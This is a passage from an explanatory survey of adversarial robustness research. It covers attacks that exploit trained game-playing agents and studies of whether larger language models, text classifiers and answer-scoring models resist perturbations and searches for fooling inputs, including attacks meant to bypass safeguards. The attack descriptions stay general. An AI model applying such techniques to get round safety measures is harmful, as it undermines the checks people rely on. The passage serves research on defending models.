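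*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways of training players for a two-player game. Some used populations of opponents, a defence that researchers have proposed for Go. Almost all the players trained by these methods were harder to exploit than one trained only in a single-player setting. But an attacker trained against a frozen copy of any of them eventually won more than half its games.

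*RevengeBench* (2026) tested how much an attacker needs to know about its target. Language models wrote programs to beat 20 fixed opponents in four games, and revised them over five rounds. They had either the rules alone, a reconstruction of the opponent's code based on its behaviour, or the real code. For every model, average win rates were highest with the real code and lowest with the rules alone. Stronger models made up much of the difference in later rounds by learning from play, so repeated games against an opponent that doesn't change can partly replace access to its code. The opponents were ordinary programs, which are probably easier to work out than a large neural network.

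A search for errors doesn't always need to train an adversary. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) examined TiZero, a program that controls a whole team in a football video game. The search tried many starting situations and kept those in which TiZero did much worse than another available player would have done. This difference, called regret, identifies errors without a human judge. The search also sorted the failures by the position of the ball, to collect many different errors.

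The search found mistakes in how TiZero finishes attacks and deals with the offside rule. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, contrasts it with the attack on KataGo, which needed computationally intensive training and tree search. As with adding stones to a Go board, a failure from a chosen starting situation doesn't show that an opponent could bring that situation about. But the variety of failures found could help with prediction, since several related failures give someone repairing the program more information than one does.

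A clear score can also mislead the search in cooperative games. An adversary trained to lower its partner's score can refuse to play, so that both score zero, which reveals nothing about the partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore required the adversary to play in a way that would make sense with some possible partner. In the kitchen game Overcooked, this adversary found a partner that relied on the two cooks moving around each other clockwise. If the other cook followed a different convention, they blocked each other's way. Refusing to play isn't a problem in Go, because one player's loss is always the other's win.

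### Whether larger language models are more robust

Researchers often measure the robustness of language models on tasks where the right answer is already known. They change the input in ways that shouldn't affect the answer and count how often the model gets it wrong. These tests avoid the problem of judging a stronger system, but they show whether such errors disappear as models grow.

Larger models are usually less affected by changes to their input that weren't chosen to exploit a particular model. *FLUKE* (2025) altered the wording of mathematics problems and compared three Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network). For spelling changes, its measure of fragility fell from 10% in the smallest model to 2% in both larger ones. For changes involving negation, it was 22% in the smallest model, 17% in the middle one and 18% in the largest.

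*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split text into different pieces from those that models normally receive. On mathematics problems in several languages, this reduced the score of a 4-billion-parameter model by 21% and that of a 14-billion-parameter model by 16%. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gave models worked examples, some with wrong answers. Across 21 models, those with greater capacity generally tolerated more wrong examples, provided they could already do the task well. Size alone didn't determine the ranking, since one model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than another with 7 billion.

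The results are less encouraging when a program searches for changes that fool the model. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tried this on models trained to classify text. On film reviews, the search fooled the smallest model (7.6 million parameters) almost every time and the largest (about 12 billion) less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one more than 50 times smaller. Larger models were better at resisting attacks meant to bypass their safeguards, probably because they had received safety training.

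Models that score other models' answers show a similar pattern. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three versions of one such model, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter version was generally the hardest to fool, and one kind of attack worked better on larger versions.

The difference between these studies resembles the difference between ordinary games and games against an adversary, though the comparison is loose because the studies used different models and tasks. A larger model may handle most changes well and still have a few weaknesses that a search can find.

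Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attack and defence require. They trained models on successful attacks and then attacked them again. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn a defence, but more computation. At every size they compared, the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so defence might eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues beyond the models studied, which had at most 14 billion parameters.
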